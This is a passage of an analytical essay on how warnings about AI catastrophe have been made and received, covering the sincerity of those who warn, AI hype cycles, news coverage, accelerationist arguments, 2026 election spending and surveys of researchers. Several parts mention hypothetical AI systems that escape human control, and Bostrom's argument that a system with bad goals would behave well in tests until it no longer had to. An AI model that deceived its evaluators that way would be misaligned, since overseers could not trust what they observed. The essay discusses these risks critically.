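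The argument from financial interest also fails if people without such an interest give the same warning. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. More than half put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Noahpinion gives the median as 5% to 10% depending on the wording of the question, so readers shouldn't rely much on the exact share. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. Hinton left Google before he began campaigning, and Bengio did not work for a major AI company. LeCun, the only one of the three who isn't worried, now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, so anyone who discounts warnings because of financial interest should discount his reassurance as well.

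The warning is older than the AI companies. The mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded. Alexander links to a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion between Yudkowsky, Dario Amodei and others about the risk of AI destroying humanity. Amodei did not work in the technology industry at the time. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he voiced concern about how to get rival organisations to cooperate on safety. It is hard to believe that he made up this fear to raise the share price of a company he would found years later. But a sincere belief can later become useful to a business, and executives can choose when to voice it and which remedies to recommend.

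Political spending is some evidence against the idea that the warnings were a plot to bring in strict regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that has fought strict AI laws. Shapira, in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, links to a *New York Times* report that Brockman later backed out of giving another $25 million. However, a company could oppose strict rules and still lobby for mild ones that suit it, and nobody can rule that out without looking at the details of each proposal.

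### What people give up in order to warn

A costly signal is an act that makes a claim more credible because an insincere person would not accept the loss it involves. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which set off the burst of attention in September 2026, is a good example. Axios' *Scoop* reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, which put about $2 million of his shares at risk. Someone who only wanted to raise the value of their shares would have stayed, or at least signed.

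Coxon's departure is imperfect evidence that he is sincere, because he still owns shares in OpenAI. His warning could raise their value by persuading investors that AI is immensely powerful, or lower it by leading governments to restrict the leading companies. He has also become famous, which some people value more than money. Even so, leaving when he did probably cost him a great deal, and is hard to explain as salesmanship.

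Many people who say that AI could kill everyone keep building it, and sceptics sometimes treat this as proof that the warnings are insincere. Zvi Mowshowitz, who believes the warning, concludes in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that most of these people should stop. Alexander disagrees because he thinks that if the race will continue anyway, it is better to have worried people inside the companies working on safety. An employee who accepts this reasoning can stay without being a hypocrite. But the reasoning is also convenient for someone with a large salary, so an outsider can't tell from the decision to stay whether the employee is sincere.

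Sacrifice is evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong. Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired transport worker in New York, clearly believed that Judgement Day would fall on 21 May 2011, and spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements announcing it. Unlike Fitzpatrick, Coxon had a chance to see how the technology worked and hear what the people building it said in private. His decision to give up his shares is a good reason to believe his report that many of them fear extinction. Whether their fear is justified depends on the technical arguments, which his sacrifice does not affect.

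Bender's complaint holds even if every warner is honest. Someone who studies how algorithms affect welfare claimants may have as much to tell a government as someone who builds the algorithms, but is heard less often. Sincere executives can propose rules that happen to favour their own companies. Paul Dixon, a doctoral student whose reply to Ball appears in Prospect's *Letters* (2026), suggests listening to the insiders but having independent, democratic institutions evaluate and regulate AI. ExxonMobil's scientists were insiders too, and their forecasts were good, but outsiders could check them against public temperature records. Much of the evidence about the newest AI systems is held inside the companies, so regulators would need access to it to check insiders' claims.

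## How enthusiasm shaped public talk about AI

People who fear an AI catastrophe sometimes complain that enthusiasts dominate public talk about the technology. Whether this is true depends on the country, the year and what counts as optimism. Many people are optimistic about how fast AI will advance or about how much good it will do, but not both. Yudkowsky expects AI to become extremely powerful and to kill everyone. Other people see little to fear because they expect AI to disappoint.

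### How promises become obligations

Sociologists of expectations study how predictions about a technology affect people before anyone knows whether the predictions are true. Harro van Lente, who helped develop the field in the 1990s, described a cycle that starts when researchers promise something remarkable. The promise attracts money and staff. Funders set targets based on it, and rivals join in because they fear missing out. The researchers then have to deliver what they had only hoped for. By this stage many people's salaries and investments depend on the promise, so they have a reason not to doubt it in public.

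Computer chips are the standard example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, which he later changed to every two years. Each chipmaker assumed that its rivals would keep up this pace and planned to match them. The industry published timetables of the inventions it would need. Moore's prediction held for decades partly because companies worked hard to make it come true.

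The evidence for this cycle comes mostly from case histories, which make cause and effect hard to separate. A promise may attract money because it is sound, and planning would not have helped chipmakers if physics had not allowed smaller components. The theory also can't predict which promises people will keep. It applies to fears as well as hopes, since the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic gave the dangers of AI as a reason to build it themselves, and investors have put many billions of dollars into the two companies.

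### Early forecasts and the cuts that followed

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. A computer beat the world chess champion 29 years later than they predicted. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, who had co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, predicted that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating AI within a generation.

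Early AI researchers had some grounds for confidence, because their programs could already prove simple theorems and play a decent game of draughts. But these programs worked by searching through possibilities, and the number of possibilities grows rapidly as a problem gets longer. If there are ten options at each step, a three-step problem has 1,000 possible solutions and a twelve-step problem has a trillion. The mathematician James Lighthill made this criticism in a 1973 report for the British government's science funding body, which then stopped supporting AI at most universities.

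American funders had already lost patience with machine translation. After a demonstration in 1954, its supporters expected to solve the problem within five years. In 1966 an expert committee found that computers were still slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and the government cut funding. In the mid-1970s the Defense Department's research agency also cut its spending on AI. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at the time, later recalled that his colleagues had promised the agency far too much. When they fell short, they felt unable to promise less in their next proposal, so they promised more. This is almost exactly van Lente's cycle, although the agency also cut spending because Congress had told the military in 1969 to fund only research with a direct military use.

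The same thing happened in the 1980s, when companies bought "expert systems", programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. Minsky, by then more cautious, was among those who warned in 1984 that enthusiasm for AI had become excessive. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of these programs collapsed in 1987, at the start of what researchers call an AI winter.

### Newspapers before ChatGPT

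Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, examined *New York Times* coverage from 1986 to 2016. They searched more than 3 million articles and found about 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers rated each paragraph from pessimistic to optimistic about the future of AI and marked any specific hopes or fears. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

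This is good evidence that optimism used to dominate, at least in one influential newspaper. But the ratings combined optimism about progress with optimism about its effects. A report of a technical breakthrough could count as optimistic even if nobody in it said the breakthrough would help people.

Some fears grew while the overall tone stayed positive. The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled from its 1980s level. But there were only 231 such mentions in 30 years, and Fast and Horvitz counted a mention even if just one of the three workers had marked it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses, about a fifth of the paragraphs it picked out were mistakes. Complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988, after the market collapsed, and the newspaper's coverage of AI was lowest in 1995.

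Journalists' choice of subjects and sources may help explain the positive tone. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen and Nielsen analysed eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* reports that nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements and initiatives, from running shoes to sex robots. A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice the number that relied on academics and six times the number that relied on governments. Journalists presented AI as an answer to problems ranging from cancer to coffee delivery, and rarely asked whether something else would work better. Brennen linked this to cuts in specialist science and technology reporting.

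An article based on industry sources can still be gloomy. Elon Musk, who appeared in 12% of the articles, was selling cars that he said would soon drive themselves while warning that AI could destroy humanity. The British study shows that companies strongly influenced what journalists wrote about, but it doesn't show that readers came away hopeful.

### Newspapers after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that 18 popular English-language news sites published in the six months before that date and the six months after. The average number of articles per month rose from 132 to 842. They used software to search the sentences about AI for language related to danger, such as "risk", "harm" and "warn", and found it in 37.7% of articles before the release and 44.8%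 after.

The role of AI in these sentences changed more than that modest rise suggests. Two people read 400 of the sentences about danger, half from before the launch and half from after it. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. In the rest of the earlier sentences, AI had no clear role or a different one, such as protecting people from some other danger. Much of the increase came from everyday problems, such as fraud and cheating in exams. Vague references to the dangers of AI also roughly doubled, to nearly 30% of the sentences.

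ChatGPT may not have caused all of this. Geoffrey Hinton began his public warnings in the last month of the study, and the mix of news sites also changed. For example, only about 1% of the Fox News articles came from before the launch. If the sites that became interested in AI later were gloomier from the start, average coverage would have become gloomier even if no site had changed its tone. Even after the launch, more than half of the articles contained no language of danger.

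Coverage also differs between countries. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) studied 12,924 English-language articles, 8,924 about AI and 4,000 for comparison. The articles were published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Two language models identified each article's moral, such as a lesson about risk or progress. North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those from elsewhere to have a cautionary moral.

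Piper and Pearman think that most of this gap reflects a general habit of negative reporting. When they allowed for the tone of each article, the gap shrank to 5.0 points. This adjustment may remove too much, since an article can be negative because its writer is worried about AI. The comparison articles are better evidence. In North America, 33% of the articles about AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions, but North American articles about other subjects were negative even more often, at 41%.

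Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, found that left-leaning American outlets wrote most about social, economic and environmental harms, while right-leaning ones wrote most about criminals and others who misuse AI. A newspaper can therefore publish many articles about AI's dangers without saying much about human extinction.

### What enthusiasts argue

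In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans drew on 57 interviews with AI professionals and on millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They identified three main debates about AI, one of which included whether to speed it up or slow it down. The best-known argument for speeding it up is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which Marc Andreessen published in October 2023. Andreessen credits technology with nearly all lasting improvement in human life, and lists existential risk and the precautionary principle among the ideas holding progress back.

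Andreessen's views overlap with those of effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022. One of its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, argued under the name Beff Jezos that life and intelligence tend to spread because they are good at capturing and using energy. He also argued that people should help them spread by letting technology and markets grow freely. Some of his followers would not mind if machines eventually replaced humans. Few other enthusiasts go that far, and their main arguments don't depend on accepting that outcome.

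One of these arguments is that delaying AI will lead to preventable deaths. Andreessen called deaths that AI could have prevented, had people not held it back, "a form of murder". About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI led to medicines that prevented a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths.

A delay could still save more lives than it lost if it made AI safer. With 8 billion people alive, reducing the chance of extinction by 0.075 percentage points saves 6 million lives on average. Someone who puts the risk at 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, should accept a year's delay if it would remove more than about 1.5% of that risk. Andreessen, who puts the chance of catastrophe at zero, has no reason to accept a delay. This calculation leaves out economic growth, which is a reason to hurry, and the loss of future generations,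 which is a reason for caution. It also assumes that people would use the extra year to make AI safer.

Enthusiasts often doubt that slowing down would help, because rivals would not wait. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company, Meta, makes this argument in *The Future is for Everyone*, a long Meta manifesto from August 2026. He writes that AI companies copy one another's innovations within months, so a two-month lead is extremely valuable, and that slowing American releases by even one month could let other countries get ahead. He allows that taking more time over new risks may be safer when the American lead is longer than a few months.

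This is a strong argument against one country or company slowing down alone, but a weaker one against an agreement in which all the leading countries slow down together, if each can check what the others are doing. Winning the race would also do the winner little good if it then lost control of its AI.

Zuckerberg's main argument is that the greater danger is a few people, or one AI, holding all the power. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. A single owner of a superintelligent hacker could break into almost any computer, but if everyone had one, they could use it to find and fix the weaknesses in their own computers. He concludes that companies should give superintelligence to everyone, so that people and their AI systems keep one another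 in check.

Some people in the worried minority also fear that a small group could use AI to seize power, and Zuckerberg is right that strict control of AI could help such a group do so. But in his examples, defence can keep up with attack. A new virus may spread faster than anyone can make a vaccine, even if attackers and defenders have equally good AI. Zuckerberg admits that there is little past experience for judging the biological risk, and he proposes changing course if harmful cases appear. That would work for small attacks, but it could be too late if the first attack was catastrophic.

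Spreading AI widely would not necessarily keep it under control either. According to an article in the newsletter Platformer, Zuckerberg treats safety as a matter of who holds power, when the more basic problem is whether people can control the systems at all. Zuckerberg anticipates this objection, arguing that people will not give sensitive tasks to AI they don't trust, so if billions of people come to rely on their AI agents, companies must have solved the alignment problem. But people often trust products that later turn out to be faulty. If many agents had the same hidden fault, they might fail together instead of checking one another.

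Zuckerberg also concedes that an AI that kept improving itself could become more powerful than all the others combined. He proposes that the companies devote most of their computing power to serving people and only a minority to self-improvement. This would require rivals to show restraint, and his argument about the race suggests they won't.

### When enthusiasts said that AI was slowing down

Enthusiasts don't always predict rapid progress. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes the reaction to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said it felt like a "PhD-level expert" in every subject, but many users found it disappointing. David Sacks, the investor who led AI policy for the Trump administration, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, wrote that the idea of imminent AGI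 had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong".

One disappointing product was weak evidence that AGI was further off, and the following year an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Even if AGI had been further off, that would not have made it safe. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the best-known members of the worried minority, said that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Several others admitted that they now expected dangerous AI slightly later than before and were relieved to have more time.

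The episode shows how an enthusiast's broken promise can discredit people who warn about the same technology. Altman and the worried minority disagreed about whether powerful AI would be good for humanity, but both expected it soon. When Altman's product fell short, officials who wanted fewer rules used the disappointment against people who wanted stricter regulation.

### Money in the 2026 elections

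As Americans became more uneasy about AI, some companies tried to sound more reassuring. Fortune (2026) reported in July that many technology executives had softened earlier comments about harm to workers, and that Zuckerberg had released a short video with the message that the future was for everyone. The industry also spent heavily on the November congressional midterms, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) described the start of the contest between two main networks. The table combines figures from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

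| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Light federal rules in place of state laws | Stricter rules for AI |
| **Main donors** | Greg Brockman of OpenAI; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave about half |
| **Money raised** | $125 million | $80 million |
| **Spent on the elections** | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| **Candidates elected** | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

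The success rates are weak evidence of which network was more persuasive, because Leading the Future backed many candidates who were almost certain to win. The clearest test was a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June, in which Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him, and he lost. Two other legislators who had written state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

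Neither network opposes AI, and both get most of their funding from the technology industry, so the contest was mainly over how strictly to regulate AI. According to Platformer, Meta had also set up four committees of its own to fight state regulation and planned to spend $65 million in 2026.

Enthusiasts didn't seem to expect voters to share their enthusiasm. Gold noted that one of Leading the Future's first advertisements praised a Texas candidate for promoting American technology but never mentioned AI directly. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), citing an analysis by The Intercept of spending up to late October, reports that the two networks had put $50.7 million into the primaries but only 5% of their direct spending into contested races in the general election. The Intercept concluded that they held back once they saw how unpopular AI and its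 data centres were.

*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that several Democrats won by campaigning against the industry or its data centres. Democrats did well across the country, so some of these candidates might have won anyway. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, but HR NEWS reports that voters did not rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes.

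### Experts, insiders and the public

AI experts and the public differ most when pollsters ask whether AI will do good. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025, is based on 2024 surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 people who had presented or published work at AI conferences.

| | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
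| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| They feel more excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| They worry more about too little regulation than too much | 56% | About 60% |

Experts may be more hopeful because they know more, but people who are hopeful about AI are also more likely to make it their career. Even so, 55% of experts had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. The share was 60% among those working at universities and 39% among those in business. An expert can also think that AI will probably benefit the country and still believe there is a 5% chance that it will wipe out humanity.

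Insiders also expect AI to be able to do more than the public does. In *The AI expectations gap* (2026), Sacher, Cotter and colleagues report that 91% of the Anthropic staff who answered a survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 1,334 staff and 10,980 members of the public took part in August, and that the public's figure rose to 44% in a separate poll in September. On average, the staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, while American workers expected it to do 28% of theirs.

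These answers do not show that the staff are more optimistic about AI's effects. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their work also expected higher unemployment. Many people building AI fear extinction, according to Jacob Coxon, and people who expect AI to become extremely capable have more reason to fear it.

Anthropic's staff and the public mostly agree about what AI can do now. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, an Italian article on the survey, reports that about a quarter of each group thought AI could already plan, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. But about 90% of the staff expected it to do so by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. The article argues that if the staff's inside knowledge explained this gap, the two groups would also disagree about the present. But inside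 knowledge could still explain the gap, because staff can see how quickly unreleased models are improving. They may also have joined Anthropic because they already expected rapid progress, and many will become richer if investors expect it too.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the guidance of nuclear missiles, suggested in 1990 that people who build a technology are often less certain about it than people who only use it, because the builders see what goes wrong. With AI, confidence seems to rise with closeness to the technology. Researchers listed eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, and asked whether AI would be able to do at least seven of them by 2030. Among Americans who had never used AI, 28% thought it would, compared with 56% of those who regularly used it at work and 96% of Anthropic's staff. But the staff include salespeople and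 lawyers as well as engineers, so the survey is only a rough test of MacKenzie's idea.

Most people have mixed views of AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, found that people tend to welcome AI when, for example, it helps a doctor make a diagnosis, but distrust it when it replaces human judgement or threatens their rights. Hardly any of the studies asked about AGI. According to The Decoder, 48% of the 51,993 Americans Anthropic surveyed in late 2025 chose curing diseases as one of their main hopes for AI, while 64% worried that it would lead to job losses.

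People in poorer countries seem more hopeful about AI. The Insider's *Anthropic опросила более 80 тысяч пользователей чат-бота Claude*, a Russian report, describes interviews with more than 80,000 users of Anthropic's chatbot in 159 countries. People in Africa and South Asia were twice as likely as Europeans and Americans to say that nothing about AI worried them. Many saw AI as a way round a shortage of teachers or of money to start a business. But everyone interviewed had already chosen to use the chatbot, so other people in their countries may be less hopeful.

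In the United States, optimism about AI has been strongest among the people whose support AI companies needed first. Investors paid for the data centres, engineers joined the companies, and the Trump administration sided with the industry against state regulation. Van Lente's cycle can continue without a hopeful public, as long as funders and staff believe the promise. But companies also need towns to accept their data centres and legislators not to pass stricter laws, and in 2026 public distrust began to make both harder to secure.

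## How the worried minority tried to be heard, 1950 to 2025

While enthusiasts promised that machines would soon think, a few scientists asked what would happen if they did. For half a century, these scientists mostly spoke out individually. Their successors founded an institute, wrote for academics, collected famous signatures, appealed to the public and campaigned for laws. They often won attention but seldom changed what companies or governments did.

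### Scientists who spoke alone

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said on BBC radio that he expected thinking machines to overtake people quickly and eventually take control (Turing, 1951, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*). In another broadcast that year, quoted in *Mocking AI Panic*, he called the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and said that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years. He did not ask anyone to act on it.

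The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, wanted people to act. In 1949 the *New York Times* asked him for an essay on the coming machine age. He warned in it that machines would do what people asked, which might not be what they ought to have asked. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* describes how an editor rejected his first draft, asked for a second and then wanted to combine the two. Wiener declined, and the newspaper never ran the essay.

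He found a larger audience a decade later with *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), which described a program that could beat its programmer at draughts after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Wiener argued that a machine that learns can therefore find strategies its designer did not foresee. It may also act so fast that people don't understand what it is doing until it is too late to switch it off. And it pursues the goal people gave it, even if they want something else. A factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible could bankrupt its owner, and a machine trained on war games might sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points. Wiener concluded that people's understanding of machines would have to keep pace with the machines' abilities.

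Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the draughts program, replied in the same journal, *Science*. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in a passage quoted by Today in Science History. He argued that any intentions a machine seemed to have were its programmer's, or followed from them by rules the programmer had set. This was a fair description of computers in 1960, but it doesn't address Wiener's example of the bottle factory, where the machine does exactly what its owner told it to. Samuel's description also fits modern AI less well, because engineers now train systems instead of writing out their rules. Samuel later referred to Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

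In 1964, the year he died, Wiener told U.S. News & World Report in *Machines Smarter Than Men?* that computers could get the upper hand, and that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness". Freethink counts his prophecies as failures. That is fair for his prediction of mass unemployment, but not for his 1960 article's warning about machines taking control, because the article gave no date.

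I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, is often listed among those who warned early about AI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he predicted that a machine cleverer than any human could design a still cleverer one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, he added, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". But he also wrote that human survival depended on building the machine early. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, Good suggested replacing "survival" with "extinction" only in 1998.

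Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave a much plainer warning in *Wired* magazine. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines were more dangerous than bombs in one respect, because they could copy themselves. He thought the only realistic answer was "relinquishment", meaning that people would stop developing the most dangerous technologies. His precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which led to an international ban in 1972. It was a poor precedent, because the Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly ran a vast weapons programme. Joy also admitted that technologies with so many commercial uses would be harder to police.

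The engineer Danny Hillis told Joy that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Others said that experts had already written about this, and a hostile reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), accused him of not knowing the earlier work. Joy found people who knew about the dangers "strangely silent" and wondered where they hid their fear, but some of them may not have been afraid. His essay became famous, but he didn't build an organisation to keep the argument going.

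### A small institute with devoted readers

In July 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, aged 20, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who paid for it. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its stated mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky wanted to speed up AI rather than warn about it, and only later decided that a superintelligent system would be dangerous by default. The institute, which took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, dates its focus on the alignment problem to about 2003.

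From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mainly tried to build communities of people who would take warnings about AI seriously. Yudkowsky started the forum LessWrong in 2009 and filled it with essays on how to reason well. He thought people had to learn to follow unfamiliar arguments before they could judge the one about AI. The institute also ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, which brought together investors, AI researchers and people who hoped to live forever.

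This strategy attracted a small and unusually committed audience, including people who later funded alignment research, but it was less effective at reaching anyone else. A busy computer scientist could dismiss the warnings without reading the arguments because Yudkowsky had no degree and had not attended high school, his followers had developed their own vocabulary, and the conference put warnings about AI next to predictions of immortality.

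### A panel of experts is asked about it

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society in the field, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI asked the panel to address "the myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists the 25 members, who were leading researchers. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar, where biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975.

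Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. Some members recommended telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were not worried. The panel was more concerned about nearer problems, and it foresaw some of them well, including malicious software that could learn about its victims. It also favoured research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, which is close to what the worried minority wanted.

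The interim report said little about why the radical outcomes were unlikely. The closest it came to a reason was that progress had been steady and, to many researchers, disappointingly slow. That was a reasonable argument in 2009, but it depended on progress staying slow. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of undated slides from about five years later, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside the field and had seemed "too alarmist". By then many researchers had changed their minds, chiefly because machines were finally learning to see and hear. Selman's account suggests that this progress did more to persuade them than better arguments did. Most of them had not expected it, and many had given up on neural networks, the method that made it possible.

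### Respectability and ridicule

The next strategy was for people who were hard to dismiss to make the same arguments. Nick Bostrom, who had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, published *Superintelligence* with the university's press in 2014. He drew on Yudkowsky's ideas but wrote as an academic philosopher, working through each possibility and the objections to it. One of his main arguments was that you can't infer a system's goals from its intelligence. Another was that good behaviour in tests may not be reassuring, since a clever system with bad goals would behave well until it was strong enough that it no longer had to. The book became a bestseller.

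That spring the physicist Stephen Hawking had written, with Stuart Russell and two other physicists, that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and "might also be the last", as quoted in *Mocking AI Panic*. Elon Musk tweeted in August that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Hawking and Musk brought a lot of publicity, but neither was an AI researcher, so specialists could easily object that they didn't know what they were talking about.

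In January 2015 a new charity, the Future of Life Institute, invited AI researchers and people worried about AI to a private meeting in Puerto Rico. Afterwards it published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The letter did not mention extinction, which made it easy to sign but meant that a signature didn't show that someone feared a catastrophe. Thousands signed, including Yann LeCun and both chairs of the AAAI panel. Musk gave $10 million towards the research the letter called for, which helped to pay for grants to 37 teams, and it was becoming possible for an academic to build a career on alignment.

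The publicity also brought ridicule. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, said in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He argued that people might settle Mars in hundreds of years and overpopulation might then become a serious problem, but nobody could work on it productively now. The comparison caught on, and Ng repeated it for years. He had sat on the AAAI panel himself. In Fortune (2016), he said he didn't object to a committee on the subject, "but I don't want to be on it". In January 2016, a Washington think tank gave its annual "Luddite Award" to people who warned of an AI apocalypse.

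Ng's joke about overpopulation on Mars contained a serious argument, that nobody in 2015 could usefully prepare for a dangerous AI because nobody knew what it would look like. But people would have generations to notice overpopulation building up, and they might not have as much warning before they lost control of AI. Russell answered that a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Ng also told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that talk of evil AI was covering up a much more serious problem, the loss of jobs.

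People ridiculed the warnings partly because they confused a distant danger with an unreal one. In 2016 Stanford's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)* found no cause for concern that AI was "an imminent threat to humankind". But few of the worried minority thought the threat was imminent.

### What AI researchers believed

Both sides claimed to speak for the experts. In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI and another former member of the AAAI panel, published an article in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat. He had asked 193 AAAI fellows when superintelligence, as Bostrom defined it, would arrive, and 80 replied. None said within ten years, 7.5% said 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said more than 25 years, and 25% said never.

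Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. A fellow who expected it in 2045 and thought it would kill everyone would have chosen "more than 25 years", and Etzioni would have counted that answer as reassuring. They pointed to an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom that asked about harm. Etzioni had criticised that survey because many of its respondents had been attending conferences on AGI or the philosophy of AI, which probably attracted people who took such ideas seriously. Both objections were sound, and neither survey combined a good sample with a question about harm.

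In later surveys, Katja Grace and colleagues put a similar question to a much larger group, researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked the researchers to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Survey | Replies | Average chance of an extremely bad outcome |
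|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 of 549 (31%) | Mean 18%, or 8% among the most-cited researchers |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | Median 5% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 of about 4,300 (17%) | Median 5% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 (about 15%) | Median 5%, mean 9% |

Researchers' median estimate of the danger hardly changed, even though they came to expect such machines much sooner. Between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT came out, the date by which they thought there was an even chance of the machines arriving moved from 2060 to 2047.

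In 2023, different groups of respondents also answered three versions of a direct question about extinction or severe disempowerment. The commonly quoted median of 5% comes from the version about "future AI advances". The version about people's inability to control advanced AI had a median of 10%. The second figure should not be higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. The extra detail probably made the danger seem more likely, as with the forecast that added an invasion of Poland.

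The low response rate is a bigger problem. If half of those who replied put the risk at 5% or more, and the 85% of researchers who didn't reply were all unworried, only about 7.5% of the field would think the risk that high. That is an extreme assumption, but people who care about the question may be more likely to answer it. The newest of these surveys, the 2024 one that Scott Alexander cited, has the same weakness.

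Researchers can also take the risk seriously without wanting to stop the research. In 2025 another AAAI panel surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, and about 70% opposed halting research on AGI until people could fully control it. Together, the surveys suggest that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, but that there is no consensus in the field that it is likely or that work should stop.

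### Three appeals in 2023

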